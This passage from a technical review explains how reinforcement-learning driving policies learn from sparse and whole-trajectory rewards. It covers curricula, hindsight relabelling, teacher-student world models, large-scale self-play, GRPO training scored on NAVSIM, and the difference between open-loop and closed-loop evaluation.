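Scores this close to the maximum may be a poor measure of how well a planner handles difficult traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a planner can largely solve Val14 by following its lane and checking for collisions, and cite PDM-Closed's lead over CaRL as evidence. On 1,000 scenes with more interaction and reactive rule-based traffic, PDM-Closed scored 24 and their own car, trained with the simple reward, scored 47.

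*CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) found in CARLA that a reward with many goals can work if the designer introduces them gradually. Saleem and Kim changed the reward in step with the difficulty of the task, and their car reached its destination in all 20 test drives on the longest routes. Without the reward and difficulty schedules, it did so in 55%. Two other PPO cars managed only 5% and 10%, so much of CORAL's lead over them must come from something other than the schedules.

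Jaeger and colleagues left transfer to real cars for later work. Xiaomi has since put DriveRL on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded urban road. Xiaomi trained the policy for this with self-play on its own driving logs and mixed in recorded outputs of real onboard perception, which are less accurate than the labelled data.

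## How can a car learn when only the outcome is rewarded?

GIGAFLOW, CaRL and DriveRL all received rewards during the drive. A car rewarded only for reaching its goal must first reach it by chance, which can take an untrained car millions of attempts on a 300-metre drive. Researchers have made such rewards workable by starting with very close goals, relabelling failed drives as successes, transferring knowledge from a car trained on per-step rewards, and simulating enormous amounts of driving.

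### Moving the goal further away

In *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving*, Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette (2021) used PPO to train a car in CARLA to steer, accelerate and brake. The car received a reward of 1 if it reached the goal in time and 0 otherwise. Its inputs were an overhead map of the road, its speed, the distance it had covered and the position of the goal. There was no other traffic.

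The first goal is one metre away. The next goal is a metre further away after each success and a metre closer after each failure. Training stops when the distance reaches 100 metres. The time limit is one second per metre, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 40, so the car needs to average only 0.1 metres per second at first and 2.5 (9 km/h) by the end. The car must also cross the goal within one metre to either side and within 15 degrees of the road's direction, which leaves it well placed to continue when the goal moves further away.

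Each new goal adds very little unfamiliar driving. At 2.5 metres per second, one metre takes four steps. Once the car can drive 60 metres, its value function is roughly right over that distance, so the reward for a 61-metre drive has to propagate back only about four steps further.

Moving the goal closer after a failure keeps the task at the right difficulty. On average, the goal moves farther away when the car succeeds on more than half of its drives and closer when it succeeds on fewer. The distance therefore settles where the car succeeds about half the time, so it regularly experiences both outcomes. Without this rule, a few lucky successes can leave the car with goals it almost never reaches.

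Agarwal and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and made 100 test drives at each distance, on roads the car had not practised:

| Training | 20 m | 50 m | 100 m | 200 m | 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 85% | 82% | 66% | 41% |
| Goal never moves closer | 51% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Same time limit at every distance | 36% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No limits on position and heading at the goal | 87% | 44% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

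The reward is simple, but the car learned to drive 100 metres reliably only with all three of these hand-made rules. The designers also divided the task by hand, training separate policies for driving straight, turning left and turning right, and a navigation system switches between them. A single policy for all three manoeuvres stopped improving at about 40 metres.

The car cut the inside of bends, which broke traffic rules. A penalty for leaving the lane centre would have discouraged this. The car averaged 10.5 km/h, barely above the minimum. With the discount factor (gamma) of 0.99 used in training, driving 100 metres twice as fast would have made the arrival reward worth 5.6 times as much at the start of the drive. The car may have had too little practice to learn to drive faster, because training ended as soon as the goal distance reached 100 metres.

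Training took only eight hours on one GPU, but the road was empty. Distance is a poor measure of difficulty in traffic, since crossing 20 metres of a busy junction can be harder than driving 100 metres on a clear road.

### Relabelling a failed drive

*Hindsight experience replay*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, leaves the task unchanged and adds altered copies of past drives. According to *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019), the algorithm stores each drive once with its original goal and once with a place the car reached as the goal, and recalculates the rewards for the new goal.

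Suppose the car takes a wrong turn at step 180 of the 300-metre drive and is 40 metres down a side street when the episode ends at step 220. With a gamma of 0.99, the same drive can produce these records:

| Goal in the record | Reward | Return seen from step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The original goal | 0 throughout | 0 |
| The place in the side street | 1 at step 220 | 0.30 |
| A point on the main road, passed at step 120 | 1 at step 120 | 0.82 |

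The original record contains no reward to learn from, but the car can learn from the others how to follow the main road and how to turn into the side street. The policy must receive the goal as an input so that it can apply what it learns about one destination to another. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) adds that the learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not choose. Q-learning is off-policy, but standard PPO is not.

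*Hindsight Task Relabelling* describes the effect as an implicit curriculum. An untrained car doesn't get far, so its relabelled goals are easy, and they become harder as it improves, without anyone having to choose the distances. But according to *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024), the method still relies on random exploration to reach the real goals, and the chance of reaching them this way falls exponentially with distance. If a car never gets near its real goal, it only learns to reach other places.

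Collisions are a harder problem. Suppose the car hits a van at step 250. If the recalculated reward depends only on the car's position, the crash counts as a success in a record whose goal is the van's location. If the reward also requires a drive without collisions, the algorithm can still use a point five metres before the van as the goal. That record receives the full reward even if the car was already going too fast to stop. A crash is a failure whatever the destination, so changing the destination cannot turn the drive into an example of avoiding the van.

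*Driving Beyond Privilege* tested hindsight relabelling in CARLA with its sparse reward. On new lane-following routes, relabelling raised the success rate from 1.2% to 45.5%, slightly above the 40.3% of a car trained on dense rewards. But the car with relabelling had more collisions than the densely rewarded car (16.9 per kilometre compared with 10.0) and crossed lane markings more often (168 times per kilometre compared with 69).

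Relabelling barely helped with overtaking. On new routes the car got ahead of the other vehicle in 44.6% of drives but succeeded in only 0.34%. A new destination does not provide an example of passing a vehicle and then returning to the lane. The settings may also have limited the method, because the relabelled goals came from within five steps, or half a second, and a car at 20 km/h covers less than three metres in that time. The car might have learned more from more distant goals.

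### Per-step rewards for the model only

The main method in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, by Khanzada and Kwon, uses dense rewards to teach a car how the world changes, but not how to drive. A *world model*, which is a neural network, compresses the car's sensor data into an internal state and predicts how that state changes after each action. The policy then trains on 15-step drives that the model predicts.

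Khanzada and Kwon first train a teacher on the dense reward, then freeze it and train a student on the sparse reward. The student learns its own world model, with an added penalty for differences between its internal states and the teacher's when both process the same drive. It learns its policy and value function from scratch and does not copy the teacher's actions. The student may therefore learn to represent its distance from the lane centre accurately without being rewarded for staying near it.

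The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Car | Lane following, practised routes | Lane following, new routes | Overtaking, practised routes | Overtaking, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, dense reward | 69.5% | 40.3% | 95.3% | 0.23% |
| Sparse reward from scratch | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Student | 92.5% | 49.5% | 93.2% | 6.2% |
| Student with hindsight relabelling | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

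The student beat the teacher in lane following and nearly matched it on the practised overtaking routes. On those routes, it completed the overtake in 93.3% of drives, compared with the teacher's 71.2%, but collided about twice as often per kilometre. Adding hindsight relabelling ruined the student's learning, and it is unclear why.

The abstract reports a 27-fold improvement in overtaking on new routes, while the introduction mentions gains of 40–60%. In absolute terms, success rose by about six percentage points, and the student still failed on 94 of every 100 drives. It collided 27.3 times per kilometre, almost as often as the teacher, which collided 28.5 times.

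The results do not show why the student learns at all. It is rewarded as rarely as the car that learned from scratch, and a better world model does not by itself get the car to the goal. Khanzada and Kwon do not report how often the student reached the goal by chance early in training. The teacher's model might also help mainly because the teacher drove well enough to see whole routes, in which case the dense reward matters only indirectly. Testing a student with a world model trained on the same drives, but without the dense reward, would help separate these explanations.

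Khanzada and Kwon conclude that passing the teacher's model to the student works better than passing on its actions, but none of the five cars in their results learned from the teacher's actions. The method runs on one GPU but needs two rounds of training. A designer still has to write a dense reward good enough to train the teacher, although flaws in that reward affect the student less directly.

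### Simulating enough driving

A fast enough simulator lets a car experience rare successes often enough to learn from them. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) generated about 2 billion steps in a day on a single GPU. That is more than six years of driving and at least 22 million attempts, so a success that happens once in a million attempts would occur about 22 times.

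Their scenes come from recorded traffic and last nine seconds, or 91 steps. One policy controls up to 64 cars, and each car's goal is where the recorded vehicle ended up. A car earns 1 for coming within two metres of its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road. The penalties arrive during the drive, but the reward is still zero at almost every step. Learning is much easier in these short scenes than on the 300-metre drive because, with the gamma of 0.99 used in training, even a reward for arriving at the last step is worth 40% of its full value at the start.

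In 10,000 new scenes, 99.81% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. These figures slightly overstate the policy's ability because many cars start next to their goals and only have to stay put. About 9% of scenes contained at least one failure, and the cars crashed roughly once every 30 minutes. The scenes had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. When Cornelisse and colleagues placed goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, only 53.5% of cars reached them, but all did after 15 more minutes of training on those same scenes.

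The second check by Knox and colleagues would reveal a flaw in this reward. A car continues after a collision, so one that collides once and still arrives earns 0.25 before discounting, while one that waits safely for others and runs out of time earns 0. Cornelisse and colleagues found that cars with distant goals tried to squeeze past others and had more collisions, which fits this incentive.

They also describe removing a car at its first collision instead of penalizing it, so that it loses only the chance to arrive. This removes the risk that penalties teach an untrained car to stand still. But most drives early in training then end within ten steps, and the cars rarely experience what comes later.

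### Choosing which scenes to practise

Much of this simulated driving teaches the car little, because the scenes are too easy or too hard for it. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, kept the same reward but let the algorithm choose the scenes. One of their rules scores each scene by

$$p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of cars that reach their goals. The score is 0.25 when half of them succeed and 0.01 when 99% do. Like the moving goal of Agarwal and colleagues, the rule favours tasks that the policy solves about half the time, but it doesn't require the designer to decide what makes a scene difficult.

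With 1,000 training scenes, cars trained on chosen scenes reached a 99% success rate on test scenes a billion steps earlier than cars trained on randomly drawn scenes, and in 77% less time. However, the test was easy because its goals lay only about a second of driving ahead, and a car could collide on the way and still count as successful. The result is good evidence of faster learning but provides little evidence of how well the cars handle long or difficult drives.

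Choosing scenes added only about 1% to the computing time, and a full run of 2 billion steps took about 60 hours on one high-end GPU. With 80,000 training scenes, favouring those with many vehicles worked as well as the best automatic rule. Koprulu and colleagues point out that choosing scenes cannot make the driving more realistic if the reward does not include realism.

### Conventions that the reward leaves out

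When copies of one policy control all the cars, they can avoid collisions by following any shared convention, including one that human drivers would not recognise. Sisask and colleagues saw this in their own policy, whose reward had several style terms but none for giving way at a stop line. They set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one scene.

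The cars were also better at avoiding pedestrians than at stopping to let them cross. They gave way to 85% of pedestrians who were already crossing, mostly by driving behind them, but stopped for only 39% of those waiting at the kerb.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that a reward for reaching a goal safely may produce cars that drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. To prevent this without adding reward terms, they first train a separate policy to imitate a small amount of recorded human driving. They then train the car by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. A penalty in the training objective grows as the car's action probabilities move away from those of the imitation policy.

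When trained with 30 minutes of human driving data, the car caused a collision in 0.7% of tests among replayed human drivers, compared with 2.1% without human data. With 30 hours, the rate was 0.8%, so the extra data had no clear benefit on this measure. Adding human data also raised the share of drives that left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%. Training took 20 billion steps, or 15 hours on one consumer GPU.

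The reward remains sparse, but the comparison with human driving guides the car's style at every step. This guidance comes from data instead of a formula, and the designer has to decide how strongly to weight it.

*TerraZero* uses no human demonstrations and instead brings back hand-written reward terms for comfort, speed, lane position and driving in reverse. It also adds scripted road users, such as jaywalking pedestrians and clusters of crashed cars, so that the policy doesn't train only alongside copies of itself. The policy scored 94.2 in reactive nuPlan traffic after training on 16 GPUs.

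All these simulators give the car exact positions instead of camera images, which makes billions of steps practical. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that draws simple camera views at 50,000 steps per second on one GPU. Simulating 20 billion steps at that speed would take 4.6 days. Training is much slower because a large camera-based network also has to run at every step.

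Rowe and colleagues therefore thought direct reinforcement learning from images would take too much computation. They train a small teacher on exact positions, with a reward that combines many terms, and then train the camera-based car to copy the paths the teacher would take. Unlike Khanzada and Kwon's student, which develops its own way of driving, this car learns the teacher's, including any bad habits the teacher's reward encouraged.

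## What does reward timing mean when a model is scored on a whole planned trajectory?

The camera-based car of Rowe and colleagues learns to plan paths by copying a teacher's paths. Many driving models from 2025 and 2026 also plan paths, but their developers then train them with reinforcement learning. These models have usually learned first from text, images and recorded driving. Each model receives a camera image, the car's recent movement and a command such as "turn left". It often writes a few sentences of reasoning, then lists the positions the car should pass through over the next four seconds. A simulator gives the whole path a single score.

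Reward timing can now refer to the model's output or to the drive. As the model writes its plan, the score is an end reward, because it comes only after several hundred *tokens*, the fragments of words and numbers that a language model produces one at a time. The same score comes almost at once on the road, since it covers only the next four seconds, or 40 metres of the 300-metre drive, and later events can't change it.

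### NAVSIM's planning score

The usual source of the score is NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real camera recordings, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, introduced. The model sees one moment of a recorded drive and commits to a path. A simulated car then follows that path for four seconds while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The PDM score, which takes its name from the same rule-based planner as PDM-Closed, is

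$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| $NC$, no at-fault collision | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 |
| $DAC$, drivable area | 0 for leaving the road, otherwise 1 |
| $EP$, progress | Distance along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely cover |
| $TTC$, time to collision | 0 if a collision is too close at any moment, otherwise 1 |
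| $C$, comfort | Depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within limits |

Dauner and colleagues removed the scenes in which a car could score above 0.8 by keeping its speed and heading. On the remaining test scenes, that strategy averages 20.6 out of 100, and the recorded human drives average 94.8.

### Four candidate paths

Most of these projects train with *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a method from language-model training. The model produces a group of different answers to the same scene, and the simulator scores each one. The advantage of answer $i$ is

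$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The group's average does the job that the value function does in PPO, so there is no second network to train.

Suppose the model proposes four paths for one scene, all of them comfortable:

| Path | Progress | Time to collision | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
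| Brisk and safe | 0.9 | 1 | 0.958 | +0.99 |
| Cautious | 0.6 | 1 | 0.833 | +0.65 |
| Fast, with a near miss | 1.0 | 0 | 0.583 | −0.03 |
| Leaves the road | – | – | 0 | −1.61 |

Training makes the first two paths more likely and the fourth, which left the road, less likely. It barely changes the probability of the near miss, because the fourth path pulled the average down to about the near miss's score. If the fourth path had been a second cautious one, the near miss would have had an advantage of −1.61. If all four paths had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the scene, however good or bad the paths were.

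The scores also imply a tolerance for risk, which the method of Knox and colleagues reveals. The brisk path has a higher average score than the cautious one as long as its chance of a collision is below 13% over a single four-second plan. Standing still safely scores 7/12, or 0.583, so it beats the brisk path only when the collision risk exceeds 39%.

### One score for every token

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it makes no difference whether the score is treated as arriving at the first token or the last. The model gets no information about which part of the answer earned the score.

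A driving model may output eight positions, half a second apart. If the car leaves the road after 1.5 seconds, the last five positions contributed little or nothing to the failure, but training makes them less likely too because the whole trajectory gets one score. It also discourages the model's reasoning, which may have been correct. Over many groups, such errors tend to cancel, as they do with any Monte Carlo return.

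Some planners produce a path by *denoising*, which means refining random numbers into a path over several steps. GRPO usually gives each of these steps the final path's score. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same practice in image generation in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*. They completed the image from each intermediate stage without further randomness and scored the result. The scores often went up and down from stage to stage. In one example, a step made two images worse, but GRPO reinforced it because both images ended up with higher scores than the others.

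Tong and colleagues instead reward each denoising step for the change in score it causes, much as return redistribution does, and give extra credit to steps that reverse the score's trend. A designer could do the same with a path planner, but completing every intermediate stage of a ten-step process takes up to 55 extra denoising steps.

### Separate credit for deciding to reason

*STEER* (2026) describes a driving model whose first token determines whether it writes out its reasoning or outputs a path directly. This choice gets its own credit because a single score makes it hard to tell whether a poor result came from the choice or from the path that followed.

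The first token also has little weight in the training objective, which averages over all tokens in an answer. A reasoned answer has about 415 tokens. STEER therefore adds a second advantage for the first token only, equal to the answer's reward minus the average reward of the answers that took the other route.

Suppose that in the example above, the model reasoned before giving the brisk path and the near miss, and gave the other two directly. The direct answers average 0.417. The near miss scores 0.167 higher, so its first token gets positive credit for choosing to reason, even though the path as a whole has a slightly negative advantage. This comparison requires the model to try both reasoning and answering directly. When the model is unsure whether to reason, STEER forces half or a quarter of its 16 attempts into each option.

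*STEER* reports what each part adds:

| Training | Chose the better route | Average tokens | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 69.3% | 363 | 89.5 |
| Plus forced attempts | 70.7% | 362 | 90.9 |
| Plus separate credit | 77.5% | 350 | 89.9 |
| Plus both | 81.1% | 315 | 91.2 |

Separate credit clearly improved the decision it targeted. It improved driving much less, adding 0.4 points on its own and 0.3 on top of forced attempts. Repeated evaluations of the same trained model vary by about 0.3 points, and the experiment does not measure variation between training runs. Most of the driving gain came from trying both routes, which changes what the model compares rather than how it divides the credit.

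The reward slightly favours reasoning. A direct answer earns 0.9 times the PDM score plus 0.1 for correct formatting. A reasoned answer earns 0.8 times the PDM score plus 0.1 for formatting, and another 0.1 if the reasoning matches the path. If both paths have a PDM score of $p$, the reasoned answer therefore earns $0.1\,(1-p)$ more when its reasoning matches the path. At a score of 0.9 the difference is only 0.01. But if both paths run off the road and score 0, the reasoned answer earns 0.2 and the direct one 0.1, so the model learns to produce reasoning in scenes where it fails either way.

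### Searching through partial reasoning

*Factor Drive* (Huang, She and colleagues, 2026) presents FactorDrive, a system that also evaluates parts of an answer but uses the results differently. For difficult scenes, it builds a tree in which each branch is a possible next step of reasoning. It completes an answer from a branch, scores the path, and passes the score back to every reasoning step that led there. Steps that have scored well get more of the remaining search.

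These intermediate values are used only to guide the search. The best answer then joins a group of eight, and GRPO gives every token in that answer the same advantage, as usual. The search raised the PDM score from 90.7 with ordinary GRPO to 91.0. Huang and colleagues give no measure of spread, so a difference this small may be due to chance. Reinforcement learning as a whole added 2.6 points, using fewer than 5,000 scenes on which the earlier model had scored below 0.8.

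STEER and FactorDrive end up with almost the same total score, but they drive differently. The table gives average subscores out of 100 before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | PDM score | No collision | On the road | Progress | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEER, before | 86.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 80.3 | 94.2 |
| STEER, after | 91.2 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 90.2 | 92.3 |
| FactorDrive, before | 88.4 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 81.9 | 95.9 |
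| FactorDrive, after | 91.0 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 83.6 | 97.6 |
| Human drives | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 |

STEER gained ten points of progress and now covers more ground than the human drivers. It comes too close to a collision in 7.7% of scenes, up from 5.8%, though the increase is less than twice the variation between evaluations. FactorDrive gained little progress but became safer on every measure.

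One model became faster and the other more careful, and one likely reason is that only FactorDrive's reward includes closeness to the path the human drove. FactorDrive weights its path reward, which combines this closeness with the PDM score, five times as heavily as correct formatting. FactorDrive and STEER also use different base models and training scenes, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison. Reward timing doesn't explain the difference, because both models received a single score at the end of each answer.

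### Episodes with a single decision

Some years earlier, Fehér had trained the ten-checkpoint path planner this way, with one planned path per episode. The listed settings include a discount factor of 0.99, but it has no effect because each episode contains only one decision.

Training took 80,000 of these one-step episodes, and good paths began to appear after about 40,000. Because there were no later decisions to consider, the agent's value network learned to predict the score of a path. Fehér suggests using that prediction to judge in advance whether a car can physically complete a manoeuvre. In a test with a real car at 40 km/h, the planner moved the car 7.5 metres sideways over 47 metres, and the car stayed within 0.31 metres of the planned path on average.

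Fehér stopped using one-step episodes when the obstacle was a pedestrian crossing the road, because the car then has to revise its plan as the pedestrian moves. NAVSIM scenes also contain moving road users, but the planner still makes only one decision per scene. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the simulator never runs the planner again during the four seconds, so the score does not measure driving over a longer period.

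NAVSIM gives full weight to everything within its four-second limit and none to anything later, apart from the short look ahead in its time-to-collision check. A discount instead shrinks later rewards gradually.

Frequent replanning makes up for some of this. When a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, a stationary queue enters its four-second window 40 metres ahead, which leaves enough room to stop by braking at a gentle 1.25 metres per second squared. A poor choice of lane is harder to correct. Suppose the car has to turn right in 100 metres and there is a gap in the right-hand lane now. Staying in the left lane doesn't lower the current score. By the time the turn enters the window, the gap may have closed, and the plan that kept the car in the left lane has already received its full reward.

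The score also doesn't include the time the model takes to produce a trajectory. STEER takes 5.1 seconds per scene on one data-centre GPU, which is longer than the four seconds it plans for. In that time the car on the 300-metre drive would have travelled 51 metres.

### When the car has to live with its plans

In a *closed-loop* test, the car continues from wherever its last plan took it. An *open-loop* test scores each plan separately, usually from a position that a human driver reached. A planner that drifts 20 centimetres on every plan may lose no points in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test the drift can add up until the car reaches a position its training didn't cover. *BLUE* (2026), which tests a driving model in both CARLA and NAVSIM, says that NAVSIM leaves out these compounding errors and long-term interaction.

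Dauner and colleagues measured how well their PDM score predicts closed-loop results, using 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in nuPlan. It predicted them much better than a score based on distance from the human path. The agreement improved when they lengthened the scored plan, from two seconds up to eight, and when they shortened the closed-loop test from 15 seconds to four. Letting the other vehicles react made little difference, so the length of the window seems to matter more in these tests than whether other drivers respond. Dauner and colleagues warn that a high PDM score doesn't guarantee a high closed-loop score, and recommend testing in CARLA too.

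Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-2*, tested seven planners both ways. The open-loop columns give the average distance from the human path and the share of planned paths that hit something. The last column gives the share of simulated drives with a collision, in 256 dangerous scenes rebuilt from real recordings:

| Planner | Distance from human path | Collisions, open loop | Collisions, closed loop |
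|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 0.297 m | 0.98% | 43.5% |
| GenAD | 0.290 m | 0.52% | 55.7% |
| VAD | 0.262 m | 0.62% | 50.2% |
| Senna | 0.236 m | 0.29% | 31.0% |
| ResAD | 0.234 m | 0.38% | 50.9% |
| Senna-2 | 0.225 m | 0.29% | 26.9% |
| RAD-2 | 0.208 m | 0.14% | 25.0% |

The two collision rates come from different scenes, so only the planners' rankings can be compared. The three safest planners are the same in both tests. But TransFuser, which has the worst open-loop results, crashes less often in closed loop than GenAD, VAD and ResAD. Its 12-point lead over GenAD is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 256 scenes. These open-loop measures are cruder than NAVSIM's score, which might have ranked the planners more accurately.

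NAVSIM's second version is meant to evaluate driving further ahead without a full closed-loop simulation. It adds artificial follow-up scenes in which the car starts from a shifted or rotated position, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the follow-up scenes closest to the end of the first plan count most, and the weighted average of their scores is multiplied by the first plan's score. Suppose a plan scores 0.95 and ends near two follow-up scenes, one with a score of 0.9 and a weight of 0.7, the other with a score of 0.2 and a weight of 0.3. The total is 0.95 × 0.69, or 0.66, so a plan now scores lower if it ends in a position that is hard to continue from. The second version also multiplies the score by factors for driving direction and traffic lights, as the formula in *SparseDriveV2* (2026) shows. The first version had no penalty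 for running red lights.

### Scoring the drive instead of the plan

Gao and colleagues train their planner, RAD-2, on closed-loop drives based on recordings of 10 to 20 seconds. The reward then reflects later consequences, but it is harder to tell which plan caused them. They name credit assignment as a main obstacle, because a single number has to guide every choice of path during the drive, and each path has many coordinates.

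Their solution is to give reinforcement learning an easier job. One network, the *generator*, proposes 32 paths. A second network, the *discriminator*, gives each path a score between 0 and 1, and the car follows one that scores well. Only the discriminator learns from the reward for the drive, so it has to learn to rank complete paths rather than to draw them. Its safety reward is

$$r_{\text{coll}} = \min_t\,(T_t - T_{\max})$$

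where $T_t$ is the time to collision at step $t$ and $T_{\max}$ is the longest time the check looks ahead. The worst moment of the drive sets the reward, so one close call costs as much as ten equally close ones. A second reward depends on the distance covered relative to the recorded human drive, $\rho$:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = 1 + \min(\rho - 1.05,\,0) + \min(1.10 - \rho,\,0)$$

The reward is highest when the car travels 5% to 10% farther than the reference. A car that travels 20% farther earns 0.90, and one that just matches the reference earns 0.95. Both rewards can be calculated only after the whole drive. GRPO then compares drives in groups of four to calculate an advantage for each drive, and applies it to every choice of path made during that drive.

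The car keeps to a chosen path for eight steps before choosing again, so that fewer choices share the reward. A drive of 160 steps then contains 20 decisions. Gao and colleagues consider eight steps the best balance, but their evidence is weak. Collision rates for two, four, eight and 16 steps were 35.5%, 32.4%, 33.7% and 33.2%, and with 512 test scenes, chance alone could explain these differences.

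The generator learns from corrections at particular moments. Wherever the simulated car came too close to a collision, a program shortens the distance the path covers, and wherever the car lagged behind with no danger ahead, it lengthens it. The generator then imitates the corrected paths. Gao and colleagues trained the parts separately and together:

| What they trained after imitation | Drives with a collision | Drives that covered the full target distance |
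|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.3% | 51.6% |
| Generator, on corrected paths | 28.7% | 39.1% |
| Generator, with further imitation of humans | 40.3% | 52.7% |
| Discriminator | 33.7% | 72.8% |
| Both, with further imitation | 23.4% | 73.6% |

The collision figures come from safety scenes and the distance figures from a separate set of efficiency scenes. Corrections alone made the car safer but slower. The discriminator, which learned from rewards for whole drives, improved both measures without any change to the candidate paths.

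The planner still collided in almost a quarter of these deliberately difficult scenes. The simulator builds each view by shifting recorded sensor features to match the car's new position, so the other vehicles cannot react to the car. Gao and colleagues also did not train a generator directly on the reward for the drive, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from easing the credit-assignment problem.
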